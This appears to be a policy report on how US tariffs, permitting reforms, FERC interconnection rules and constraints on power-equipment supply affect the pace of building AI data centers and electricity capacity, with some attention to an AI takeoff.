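The best evidence from actual tariffs is a Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimate, reported by Almazora, that American businesses and households bore about 90% of the cost of the 2025 tariffs. Buyers of AI chips would probably bear a similar share of a chip tariff, because a supplier with a long waiting list can sell to someone else at full price.

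These costs look smaller when measured as a delay. If a tariff made data centers 15.6% more expensive and companies kept their budgets fixed, they would build about 13% less. Restoring the lost capacity would take log2(1.156), or about 0.21, doublings, which is roughly two and a half months if US compute doubles every year. That is short compared with the years it takes to build a fab, but it could matter in an intelligence explosion if the leading countries were only months apart. The chips left out of US data centers would still exist, and some would go to data centers in other countries.

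### Did tariffs bring in investment?

The administration says the threat of tariffs has already produced the factories it wanted, or at least promises to build them. It can point to Taiwan's $250 billion commitment and to TSMC's two expansions of its US plans since Trump returned to office. The White House called TSMC's Arizona project the largest foreign direct investment in US history and said it would create more than 100,000 direct jobs, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026).

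The Taiwan agreement is good evidence that tariffs influenced negotiations, because it explicitly offers tariff relief in return for building in the US. It is weaker evidence of how much extra capacity will result, because TSMC already had strong demand and the tax credit as reasons to expand in Arizona. The promised sums are also uncertain, and TSMC's $365 billion total is disputed. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) attributes the latest $100 billion to an announcement by TSMC's chief executive.

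Other trade policies can undo what a tariff threat achieves. SK hynix's subsidiary Solidigm had planned to spend about $45 billion on two flash memory plants in New York State. According to Lee, Solidigm dropped the plan after SK hynix struggled to get US permission to send more American chipmaking equipment to its factory in Dalian, China. The company had expected sales from Dalian to help pay for the New York plants. SK hynix is still building its $4 billion packaging plant in Indiana, but it does not expect mass production there until the second half of 2029.

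Uncertainty about the second phase may discourage investment. A company that expects a generous offset has reason to wait for the rules before investing, while one that fears a tariff on equipment may want to import its machines early. The October 2026 proclamation on robots and industrial machinery adds to the uncertainty because it left open a later tariff, which would raise the cost of equipping the factories that chip tariffs are meant to attract.

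## The AI Action Plan and faster permits for data centers

Faster permits have support in both parties, partly because they don't cost the government money, as subsidies do, or make equipment more expensive, as tariffs do. But they speed up construction only where a missing permit is delaying it, and most data centers need few federal permits.

### The plan's infrastructure pillar

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The plan's three pillars cover innovation, infrastructure and international policy. The law firm Davis Polk counts over 100 actions, about 30 of them in the infrastructure pillar. The table sorts the 29 infrastructure actions in AGORA's copy of the plan, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

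| Item | Actions | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | 7 | exempt routine data-center work from detailed NEPA review; open federal land; loosen air, water and waste rules; keep out technology from adversaries |
| Grid | 4 | keep existing power plants open; get more from existing lines; connect reliable new plants sooner |
| Chips | 2 | drop unrelated conditions from CHIPS Act projects; steer grants toward using AI in chipmaking |
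| High-security data centers | 2 | write security standards for military and intelligence data centers; expand classified computing |
| Workforce | 6 | identify the most needed jobs, such as electricians; expand training and apprenticeships |
| Cybersecurity of infrastructure | 3 | set up a center for sharing information about AI threats |
| Secure AI systems | 2 | improve Defense Department guidance; publish a standard for intelligence agencies |
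| Incident response | 3 | add AI failures to government plans for cyber incidents |

The heading of the permit item refers to faster approvals for chip factories and energy projects as well as data centers, but four of its seven actions are specifically about data centers and the power plants that serve them. Other factories could benefit from looser pollution rules, a stronger grid and more electricians, but only the two chip actions are about factories themselves. Eight actions deal with cybersecurity or the reliability of AI systems and would not lead to any construction.

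The plan's first pillar covers other kinds of manufacturing and calls for the United States and its allies to make drones, self-driving cars and robots. It recommends that agencies invest in manufacturing technology through existing programs, including research grants and Title III of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government fund production that the military needs. It also recommends that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, meet with companies to identify supply problems in robot and drone manufacturing. These two actions are very little for an industry like machinery, whose share of output would have to grow sixteenfold in Binder's model of a fast-growing economy.

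The plan is a list of recommendations to federal agencies and does not bind companies. Its infrastructure pillar contains no deadlines or budgets. The permit recommendations have progressed the most, because Trump turned several of them into an executive order on the day the plan came out. In December 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched a website that collects its guidance on air permits for data centers, according to TechInformed. *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the EPA exempted off-grid power plants serving data centers from some acid rain rules.

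The chip recommendations mostly endorsed what the administration was already doing, since it had begun renegotiating CHIPS Act awards before July 2025. Many of the security recommendations, such as an instruction to "continue to refine" a set of guidelines, are too open-ended to count as finished or unfinished.

### From Biden's order to Trump's

The federal effort to speed up AI data centers began before the plan. On January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, President Biden signed *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The order told the Defense and Energy departments to each find, if possible, at least three sites on their land that companies could lease for frontier AI data centers, which can train models close to the state of the art. Biden wanted the sites to have all their permits by the end of 2025 and the data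 centers to be running by the end of 2027.

In return, companies had to pay for the infrastructure and meet high labor standards. They also had to add enough new clean power to match their demand hour by hour, according to PolicyRisk's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025).

Trump revoked Biden's order that July. His replacement order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), kept the idea of using federal land, dropped the conditions on clean power and labor, and extended faster reviews to projects on private land.

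| | Biden, January 2025 | Trump, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | frontier AI data centers on federal land | AI data centers that need over 100 MW of new power, and the equipment they depend on |
| Power supply | new clean power | gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other sources that can run on demand |
| Federal land | at least three sites each from Defense and Energy | sites from Interior, Energy and Defense, with no minimum |
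| Environmental review | favors sites with few environmental conflicts | more exemptions from review and more fast-track listings |
| Who pays | companies | companies, with possible federal loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements |
| Target date for operation | end of 2027 | none |

Biden's conditions could have slowed construction, because a data center that had to wait for new solar, nuclear or geothermal plants might have opened later than one that could install gas turbines. But the clean-power rule would also have added generating capacity, and electricity supply is one of the slowest things to expand in an AI takeoff. Trump's order encourages companies to build power plants but does not require them to.

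To qualify for faster treatment under Trump's order, a project must have a sponsor that has committed at least $500 million, add more than 100 MW of electricity demand, protect national security, or be designated by one of four cabinet secretaries. Factories can also qualify if they make goods that data centers depend on, such as transformers, gas turbines and chips. A $300 million transformer plant that used 20 MW would fall below both thresholds, so it would need to be designated or shown to protect national security. A factory making machine tools or robots for general industry would probably not qualify at all.

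### Environmental reviews and fast-track listings

Under NEPA, a federal agency chooses among three levels of review for each project. If it has already found that a type of action normally does little environmental harm, it can use a categorical exclusion and skip detailed study. If the likely effects are unclear, it writes an environmental assessment. If significant effects are likely, it must prepare a full environmental impact statement.

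Trump's order pushes projects toward the lowest level of review. It required agencies to identify existing exclusions that could help data centers within ten days, and to create new ones. Under the order, federal financial help covering less than half of a project's cost should normally not trigger NEPA. If a company borrowed $4 billion from the government for a $10 billion data center, the loan alone would not ordinarily require a review, but a federal permit to fill wetlands on the site still could.

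The order also expands the use of FAST-41, a 2015 program for coordinating federal permits on large projects. An agency can list a project and its review schedule on a public dashboard. The program's director can then help it become a "covered project", which brings closer coordination among agencies. The public schedule makes delays easier to see, but FAST-41 has no authority over county zoning boards.

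The order directs the Commerce Department to start an initiative to provide financial support for qualifying projects, and other agencies to identify existing funds, but only Congress can provide new funding. The order also gives companies no right to sue an agency that ignores it.

Trump had already loosened NEPA more broadly. BCSE, a clean-energy business group, notes that an earlier order told the White House Council on Environmental Quality to propose rescinding its NEPA regulations. The council did so in 2025, and agencies now follow their own procedures. This gives them more freedom to shorten reviews, but a company that needs approval from several agencies for a project may face several sets of rules.

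### The approvals for a 500-megawatt project

Suppose a company wants to build a 500 MW AI data center on private farmland. It would also build a gas power plant on the site and a new transmission line to the grid, and it would have to fill two acres of wetland. The project qualifies under Trump's order because it needs more than 100 MW. The table lists the project's main approvals. The last column describes the permitting law that Trump signed in December 2026.

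| Approval | Who decides | Trump's 2025 order | December 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning and building permits | county or city | no effect | offers local officials technical help |
| Filling the wetland | Army Corps of Engineers, if federal law covers it | asks the Army to consider a general permit for such projects | narrows reviews and shortens the time to sue |
| Effects on water quality | mainly the state | no direct effect | limits the state's power to object |
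| Air permit for the gas plant | usually a state agency, under federal rules | tells EPA to ease the federal rules | not among its main changes |
| Transmission line | usually state regulators | faster review if the line needs federal approval | more federal authority over some interstate lines |

The company starts with the county. If the land is zoned for farming, local officials must agree to rezone it, often after public hearings, and may set conditions on noise, water use or building height. Neither executive order changes this process.

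If federal law does not cover the wetland, the company needs no permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. If it does, the company may be able to use a general permit, which approves a whole category of work in advance. The slowest option is an individual permit, which requires its own NEPA review. The Action Plan recommended exploring whether data centers need a nationwide general permit of their own. It said any such permit should cover sites as large as a modern AI data center and let companies start work without notifying the Corps. Trump's order gave the Army 180 days to study whether such a permit was needed.

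The company applies to the state for the gas plant's air permit. EPA can change the federal rules that the state applies, but state staff still have to process the application. If the plant needs a new interstate gas pipeline, federal regulators must approve the pipeline, which will need its own NEPA review. Connecting the data center to the grid is another process with its own delays.

Building on federal land instead might spare the company some local approvals, but the lease would be a federal decision that could itself require a review.

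Because several of these processes run at the same time, shortening one of them may not make the data center open much sooner. Suppose local approval takes 18 months, federal approval takes 30, and construction takes another 24 once the company has both. The time to opening is:

T = max(18, 30) + 24 = 54 months

If reforms cut federal approval to 12 months, the new total is max(18, 12) + 24, or 42 months. The project finishes only 12 months sooner, even though the federal review is 18 months shorter, because local approval now takes longer than federal approval. A project that needed no federal permit would gain nothing, and neither would one that had to wait several years for a transformer or a grid connection.

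### Supreme Court rulings

The clearest recent change in how data centers get permits came from *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), a case unrelated to AI, in which the Supreme Court greatly reduced the number of streams and wetlands that the Clean Water Act protects. POLITICO examined 95 Army Corps documents and permit records from January 2024 to June 2026 for *The 'time-consuming' permits dozens of data centers are skipping* (Willson, 2026). It found at least 26 data centers in sensitive streams or wetlands with streamlined permits, and dozens more with no wetlands permit.

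The developers of one of these projects, a Stargate data center for OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank on more than 600 acres in Milam County, Texas, had applied for a wetlands permit. After EPA told its staff in 2025 to read the court ruling even more narrowly, the developers concluded that they no longer needed the permit and withdrew the application. The administration sped up this project through the EPA guidance rather than the data-center order.

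Another ruling, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), concerned NEPA itself. The case was about a planned railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. A lower court had rejected the federal review because it didn't adequately cover the oil drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, holding that agencies don't have to study the effects of separate projects and that judges should defer heavily to agencies on how much detail a review needs.

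This ruling makes it harder for opponents to win a NEPA lawsuit. An agency reviewing a data center's wetlands permit, for example, probably does not have to study emissions from a separate power plant in another county. The ruling should help pipelines and transmission lines more, because they need federal approval more often than data centers do.

When NEPA requires a full impact statement, agencies have taken an average of 4.5 years from announcing the statement to making a decision, and more than six years in a quarter of reviews, according to a White House finding cited by TechInformed. The White House Council of Economic Advisers gives a more recent average of 4.2 years and about 1,700 pages, according to EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026). Both figures cover many kinds of infrastructure projects, so they are a poor guide to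 data center waits. They also don't measure the effect of Trump's order, because reviews that took more than four years and finished by 2026 began before he signed it.

### The permitting law of December 2026

Executive orders can't rewrite NEPA, and the next president can revoke them, as Trump did with Biden's. Supporters of faster permits therefore also wanted a law.

In December 2025 the House passed the SPEED Act by 221 votes to 196. Construction Owners' *House Advances SPEED Act to Accelerate AI Projects* (2025) reports that supporters saw the bill as critical for expanding AI. It would have reduced the number of federal decisions that trigger a NEPA review and let agencies consider only the immediate effects of a decision. According to ION Analytics, it would also have set a 150-day deadline for challenging a permit under NEPA. Critics, including Representative Jared Huffman, said it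 went too far in restricting reviews and public comment.

The SPEED Act did not become law in that form. Two Republican and two Democratic senators negotiated a broader bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, and announced a deal on September 30, 2026. The Senate waited until after the midterm elections and passed it on November 19 by 62 votes to 33. The House passed it on December 1 by 249 to 176, with 46 Democrats in favor. Trump signed it two days later, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

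The law gives agencies one year to complete an environmental assessment and two years for an impact statement. After an impact statement, agencies that took part in the review have 90 days to decide on any remaining permits, and other agencies have 120. Opponents have 150 days to bring certain lawsuits under the Clean Water Act. According to *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (Geman, 2026), the law also makes it harder for the government to revoke a permit. Renewable energy companies particularly wanted that protection because the Trump administration had blocked several large wind projects.

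Congress had already set deadlines of one and two years in 2023, but agencies could extend them. The new law will save time only if agencies meet its deadlines, which takes enough staff as well as legal pressure. By early December 2026, the law had not affected construction. Agencies have 180 days to revise their rules, and federal energy regulators have 18 months to write a new rule for planning power plants and transmission lines together.

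The council estimates that completing every impact statement within two years would eventually raise annual GDP by 0.28% to 0.56%. This forecast comes from the president's own economists and assumes that agencies meet the deadline. Trump promised far more at the signing. *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (Portuondo, 2026) reports that he predicted the largest infrastructure boom since the interstate highways, and that his administration expects $1.5 trillion of new energy investment.

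Cutting the average time for an impact statement from 4.2 years to two would matter greatly for the power supply in a takeoff. In Binder's more cautious case, US electricity and other utilities take about four years to double for the first time, so saving 2.2 years would gain about half a doubling. But two years would still be very slow if the rest of the economy doubled every year, because its output would quadruple in the time an agency took to write one statement. To keep up, a government would have to approve standard designs and suitable sites in advance.

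Data centers dominated the argument over the bill even though it also covers transmission lines, pipelines and public transit. The Center for Biological Diversity's *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill’s Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (2026) called the bill "a golden ticket for huge AI data centers and tech billionaires". Some supporters replied that it would not help data centers at all and would make them pay for the grid upgrades they need. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) rejects both descriptions because the bill does little for a data center's own building permits, but data centers will benefit if transmission lines and power plants get built sooner.

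### Progress on federal land

Both presidents hoped that federal land would save companies time, since the government already owns it and some sites have strong power connections. The Energy Department asked companies for ideas in April 2025, and in July it chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. In September, the law firm Pillsbury still described the department's efforts as only groundwork for later development.

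Biden had wanted every permit in place by the end of 2025, but Trump's order dropped that target and set no new one. A company that wins a site must still negotiate a lease, complete environmental reviews, order equipment and secure enough power. Federal land shortens the search for a site, but that search is seldom the slowest part of a large project.

### Local opposition and the November ballot

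Most data centers stand on private land, where state and local officials decide whether they can be built. Those officials face voters who increasingly oppose data centers. Heatmap News found that 71% of Americans would oppose one near their home, up from 42% a year earlier. In a September 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, about three in five said they would not want a new one in their community.

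In the November 3, 2026 midterms, voters passed more than 40 local measures to pause or restrict data centers, including at least 17 total bans, according to Liu and colleagues. Newly elected Democratic governors in at least nine states had also campaigned on pausing or restricting data centers.

Opponents of data centers worry most about higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and many also object to noise and waste heat. Concern about pollution has grown as more companies plan their own gas plants. Liu and colleagues cite a BloombergNEF estimate that completing all the gas plants planned for data-center sites would raise emissions from US power generation to about 10% above their 2025 level.

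Secrecy has made the opposition worse. Near Canton, Ohio, Krista Meredith, a nurse practitioner, learned of an Amazon-backed data center only after construction equipment had arrived. The project had received its only federal permit months earlier, with no chance for public comment. Willson reports that hundreds of people signed a petition against the data center. A faster federal process can therefore cause delays elsewhere, because residents who have no say in the permit can turn to the zoning board, the courts or the ballot.

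Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 106 data centers, worth about $198 billion in planned spending, in the first half of 2026, according to Data Center Watch, a monitoring project of the AI company 10a Labs. The total combines canceled projects with those that may have been delayed by only a few months, so it overstates how much computing capacity the country will permanently lose.

Developers have responded with concessions. Amazon has stopped circulating nondisclosure agreements about its construction plans and told POLITICO that it tries to choose sites where it can leave streams and wetlands undisturbed. Companies and the law's supporters also promise that data centers will pay for the grid upgrades they require. Jacob Hochard, an economist at the University of Wyoming, expects developers to offer more visible benefits, such as roads, schools and hospital improvements. For a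 company short of compute, a new school costs very little compared with a year's delay to a multibillion-dollar data center.

A town that bans data centers usually delays a company only until it finds another site, and the country has many. Statewide limits would do more damage, especially in states such as Texas and Georgia, where new governors campaigned on restrictions. In an AI takeoff, the conflict would probably spread beyond data centers, since communities could raise the same objections to thousands of new power plants and factories. The December law leaves most of their authority to refuse such projects in place.

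## Electricity supply and grid connections

In crowded parts of the grid, connecting a fully permitted data center takes longer than building it, which takes about two years. In 2024 Dominion Energy, which supplies most of Northern Virginia's data centers, told developers that sites needing more than 100 MW could wait up to seven years for a connection.

### How a data center gets power

The company behind the 500 MW project on farmland would start by asking the local utility for interconnection, the process by which a power plant or large electricity user gets the approval and equipment to join the grid. Engineers simulate the grid with the extra demand to check whether any line or transformer would overload during peak use or after other equipment failed. If so, the utility designs upgrades, and the company signs a contract and puts up financial security. The utility then orders transformers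 and switchgear and builds the lines and substation.

The region also needs enough power plants to meet its peak demand. A new plant needs an interconnection study too, since its output can overload lines. Regional grid operators study plants in batches, so a project that misses one must wait for the next. *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project to PJM's interconnection study cycle* (Howland, 2026) reports that the nuclear company Oklo expected a delay of at least 18 months for a 750 MW project in Virginia that missed the current batch.

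| Step | Wait |
|---|---|
| Grid study for a data center | 90 days under the fastest new process; one year in another region's proposal |
| New lines and substations | often several years; up to seven for a whole connection in Northern Virginia (2024) |
| Large transformer | about two and a half years (2025) |
| New power plant, from grid request to operation | nearly five years for plants finished in 2023 |
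| Large gas turbine | about four years of one leading maker's output already under contract (end of 2025) |
| Data center building | about two years |

The transformer figure comes from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, and the power plant figure comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The turbine figure is based on the order book of GE Vernova, an American manufacturer.

Suppose the grid study for the 500 MW project takes one year and the upgrades take five. The data center could then open in six years, although constructing the building would take only two. If the grid operator finished the study in 90 days and let the data center draw power before the upgrades were complete, the wait for the transformer would determine the opening date, and the project could open in about two and three-quarter years. A company that ordered the transformer when the study began would save another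 90 days but risk owning one it couldn't use.

A company can avoid most of this by generating power on site, usually from gas. It then needs a turbine, an air permit, a pipeline and spare generators in case one breaks down. Smaller engines, fuel cells and truck-mounted turbines can be delivered sooner than large turbines, but most produce more expensive power. Many companies therefore use on-site generation to open early and still apply for a grid connection.

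### FERC's rules for large loads

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales. States regulate local utilities and decide which power plants to build. Authority over data centers is hard to divide because they buy power locally but can overload an interstate grid.

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider a national rule for "large loads", or customers with very high demand. He wanted final action by April 30, 2026, according to ACEG's *FERC Docket Tracker* (2026). On June 18, FERC instead ordered the six regional grid operators it oversees to defend their rules or propose better ones. According to the law firm Day Pitney, FERC reasoned that this would be faster than a national rule and would suit regional differences. Foley & Lardner notes in *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders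 to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* that the orders did not themselves change any operator's rules.

FERC proposed to define a large load as a commercial or industrial site with a peak demand of at least 50 MW and a high-voltage connection. It asked for faster studies, clearer costs, rules for customers beside power plants, and new services for customers that can reduce their electricity use. The table shows the main changes in three regions: PJM, which runs from Virginia to Illinois; SPP, in the central plains; and MISO, which covers 15 states, mostly in the Midwest.

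| Region | Change | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SPP | decisions on large loads within 90 days | approved in January |
| SPP | interruptible power for up to seven years while utilities build upgrades | approved in June |
| PJM | fast track for up to ten power plants a year, each adding at least 250 MW | approved in June; ends after 2027 |
| PJM | service cuts during shortages for large loads without matching new generation | FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9 |
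| PJM | one-year joint study of large loads and power plants | proposed on November 16 |
| MISO | quicker studies of about 125 GW of waiting generation and storage | approved in November |

PJM expects its fast track to produce a connection agreement in about ten months, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026). A plant must be able to start operating within three years, and its owner must deposit $15,000 per MW, or $3.75 million for the smallest eligible project. These conditions keep out speculative proposals. They also favor developers that already have a site and a turbine order, so the fast track does little to speed up plants that are still waiting for equipment.

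PJM's rejected plan was the most direct attempt to make data centers bring new supply. FERC found that it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). Five weeks later, PJM and four other grid operators (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*) filed the proposals that FERC had requested in June. Besides PJM's joint study, the proposals include plans for flexible demand, customers that supply their own capacity, and clearer costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

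FERC's June orders do not cover some of the busiest data-center markets. They exclude most of Texas, which has a separate grid. FERC only encouraged utilities outside the six regions, including most of those in the Southeast, to propose similar changes, according to its *Items E-7 through E-12* (2026). FERC left the national rulemaking open, and Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate the solutions if the grid operators failed to fix the problems (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

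### Getting more from the existing grid

Utilities build enough capacity for the few hours of highest demand each year, and much of it sits idle the rest of the time. A data center that can cut its use of grid power in those hours can therefore connect before the utility builds more. It might move computing work to another region, pause a training run, or switch to batteries or backup generators.

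In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new demand the existing US power system could serve if new customers sometimes cut their electricity use. They compared hourly demand in 22 areas with each area's past peak. The system could supply about 76 GW of new demand if those customers gave up 0.25% of their yearly use, and about 126 GW if they gave up 1%. These estimates cover generating capacity but not whether particular transmission lines could carry the power, so the amount available at a given site could be much smaller.

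AI companies have a strong incentive to accept brief cuts in their power supply in exchange for an earlier grid connection. Giving up 0.25% of a year's electricity is equivalent to shutting down for about 22 hours, while opening a year late loses 8,760 hours. Savalia (2026), in *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives*, expects flexible customers to get power sooner. The AI Action Plan recommended using backup generators at peak times, according to the American Public Power Association.

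Flexible demand is probably the quickest way to supply electricity for an intelligence explosion, since it uses plants and lines that already exist. But once data centers are using all the idle capacity, further growth requires more generation.

### Emergency orders for old coal plants

The administration has also kept old plants from closing. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order a plant to run temporarily during a war or an emergency. POWER Magazine's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* logs the orders since May 2025. The affected coal plants are in Washington, Indiana, Michigan and Colorado, according to Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026).

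The main test case is the 1,560 MW J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan. Its owner, Consumers Energy, planned to close it on May 31, 2025, and had arranged replacement power that state regulators and the grid operator, MISO, approved. The Department of Energy ordered the plant on May 23 to stay open.

On September 11, 2026, the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals ruled in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) that the first Campbell order was unlawful. The court held that the Department of Energy may use its emergency power only when a shortage threatens substantial harm and requires immediate action by the department rather than the states. It rejected an interpretation that would have let the department choose its preferred power sources for a state. The department asked the full court to rehear the case and issued a seventh Campbell order in November (Daly,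 2026, *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*).

The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Saves Midwest from Losing Critical Coal Generation* argues that the Campbell coal plant ran every day during Winter Storm Fern and probably helped save lives. Environmental groups reply that there is no evidence it ever prevented an outage. The plant's operation during the storm shows that it was useful, but not that the region would have lost power without it.

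The owner of the Campbell coal plant in Michigan has spent more than $300 million to keep it open, according to *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026). Environmental groups put the cost at over $600,000 a day, or about $385 per megawatt-day. That is more than the capped price of roughly $333 per megawatt-day that PJM agreed to pay for generating capacity in a December 2025 auction. Customers must pay for the orders even if courts overturn them, according to *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (Danis, 2026).

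The department says that more than 17 GW of coal capacity avoided closure in 2025, well above what the plants under emergency orders account for. Total US generating capacity is about 1,300 GW, so 17 GW is about 1.3% of it, or 0.02 doublings. In Binder's model, electricity initially takes about four years to double, so this would bring growth forward by about a month. Coal plants are somewhat more useful to data centers than that suggests because they can run at any hour, but keeping them open cannot replace building new capacity.

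### How much electricity data centers will need

Forecasters use different methods, and several of the standard figures predate the spending increases of 2026.

| Forecast | Method | US result |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, December 2024 | counts servers and multiplies by their power use and cooling needs | 325 to 580 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2028, up from 176 in 2023 |
| International Energy Agency, April 2025 | models equipment sales, efficiency and use | about 420 TWh in 2030, up from about 180 in 2024 |
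| Grid Strategies, November 2025 | adds up utilities' forecasts of peak demand | 166 GW of growth in five years, about 90 GW of it from data centers |

The Berkeley range equals 6.7% to 12% of US electricity in 2028. It is wide mainly because nobody knows how many AI chips companies will install or how hard they will run them. Adding up utility forecasts can count the same data center several times, because a developer may ask several utilities for power before choosing one site. Grid Strategies, a consultancy, thought data centers would probably add closer to 65 GW.

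PJM's experience in 2026 shows how uncertain demand forecasts can be. It had planned a special purchase of 6,800 MW of new supply because its regular auction fell short. After local utilities lowered their forecasts for large loads, the purchase could be as small as 630 MW, according to *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). Utilities that build for the original forecast could leave customers paying for idle plants, while waiting could delay real data center projects.

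### New capacity in the United States and China

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) and China's National Energy Administration publish the figures for completed capacity. The 2026 figures are forecasts made early that year by the EIA for the United States and by an industry council for China.

| Year | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 49 GW | about 430 GW |
| 2025 | 53 GW | about 540 GW |
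| 2026, forecast | 86 GW | over 400 GW |

China added about ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. Solar and wind made up roughly 80% of China's additions, and they produce much less energy per gigawatt than a gas or nuclear plant that runs all day.

The planned US additions for 2026 include 43 GW of solar, 24 GW of batteries, 12 GW of wind and 6 GW of gas. If solar panels average 24% of their maximum output, wind turbines 34% and gas plants 55%, the new plants would produce about 160 TWh a year. This total excludes batteries, which store energy but don't generate it. It is well above the extra 30 to 81 TWh that data centers need each year in the Berkeley forecast, before allowing for plant closures and other new demand. It is harder to supply power at peak times and in the places where companies want to build.

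### Policy against wind and solar

More than 90% of those planned additions were solar, wind or batteries, while federal policy favors plants that can run on demand. The 2025 budget law ended tax credits for wind and solar projects that begin construction after July 4, 2026, unless they enter service by the end of 2027. Projects that started earlier generally have four years to finish. The law therefore encouraged companies to rush projects, and construction will likely fall around the end of the decade, when an industrial explosion might need the capacity.

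The Interior Department has also required senior officials to approve many routine decisions on wind and solar projects. In December 2025 it halted five offshore wind projects that were under construction, citing national security, though courts soon let them resume. One was Dominion's 2.6 GW wind farm off Virginia, which will supply the same grid as the data centers facing waits of up to seven years. The permitting law of December 2026 makes such interventions harder but does not restore the tax credits.

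Supporters of this policy are right that a data center also needs power on windless nights. But solar panels and batteries are quicker to build than gas plants and don't need turbines. Even where gas provides the backup, solar and batteries reduce the fuel those plants burn and can meet part of the peak. Discouraging them makes the country more dependent on the equipment with the longest waits.

### Turbines and transformers

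GE Vernova, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan make most of the world's large gas turbines. GE Vernova expected to end 2025 with about 80 GW of orders and reserved production slots, equal to four years of production at the 20 GW annual rate it planned to reach by mid-2026. It planned to raise that rate to 24 GW by 2028. Mitsubishi announced in 2025 that it would double its turbine capacity within two years.

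All three turbine manufacturers have plants in the United States, so the country is less dependent on imports for turbines than for transformers. But the manufacturers share a small group of suppliers for the hottest parts, especially the cast metal blades. They were also left with empty factories when a boom in gas plants collapsed in the early 2000s, so they are cautious about expanding for demand that may not last. Faster permits let buyers join the queue for turbines sooner, but don't make manufacturers less cautious about expanding.

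Transformers raise voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it for customers. In August 2025, Wood Mackenzie expected US supply of large power transformers to fall 30% short of demand that year, with imports providing about 80% of the supply. Supply would have to grow by about 43% to meet that demand. Average waits had reached 128 weeks, and 144 weeks for the type that connects power plants to the grid.

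Manufacturers are expanding US transformer production. Hitachi Energy is building a $457 million transformer factory in Virginia, which it expects to open in 2028. Siemens Energy planned to start making large transformers in North Carolina in 2027. But each plant needs trained workers and a special magnetic steel that only one American company, Cleveland-Cliffs, makes. Manufacturers largely build big transformers by hand and to order, so utilities could shorten the wait by agreeing on a few standard designs. The metal tariffs, however, raise the cost of parts.

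Faster permits would help more if the government also guaranteed future orders for turbines and transformers, for instance by agreeing to buy those that private customers later declined. Suppliers would then have a reason to expand before an AI takeoff. Without a guarantee, they would probably build new factories only after the shortage had become severe.

### Transmission and nuclear programs

Federal support for transmission has been uneven. In July 2025 the Energy Department canceled a conditional $4.9 billion loan guarantee for Grain Belt Express, a new line to carry power, much of it from wind, east from Kansas. In September it launched a program called Speed to Power to identify large grid projects, and in October it guaranteed $1.6 billion in loans for the utility AEP to rebuild about 5,000 miles of lines. Replacing wires on an existing route is usually quicker than obtaining land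 for a new one.

Trump set a target of 400 GW of nuclear capacity by 2050, up from about 100 GW in 2025, and ordered regulators to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. He also wanted ten large reactors under construction by 2030. The last two large US reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took about a decade to build, so reactors that start construction in 2030 may not operate until around 2040.

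Restarting closed reactors is quicker than building new ones. In November 2025, the Department of Energy lent Constellation $1 billion for the 835 MW Crane plant in Pennsylvania, formerly part of Three Mile Island. The company hoped to restart the plant in 2027 to supply Microsoft. Few closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart. Nuclear power could matter greatly to the later stages of an industrial explosion, but one that began before 2030 would depend mainly on gas, solar and existing plants.

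### Who pays

A new data center can raise other customers' bills by requiring grid upgrades whose cost the utility spreads across everyone, and by pushing up the price of scarce generation.

A utility that spends $300 million on lines for a data center might expect to recover $10 million a year for 30 years. If the data center closes after five years, $250 million remains unrecovered, and without a protective contract other customers must pay it. Utilities increasingly demand guarantees, minimum payments and termination fees. FERC has approved such agreements for an Amazon data center in Pennsylvania and for several projects served by Commonwealth Edison in Illinois. Commissioner Judy Chang warned that contracts negotiated one by one may not be enough.

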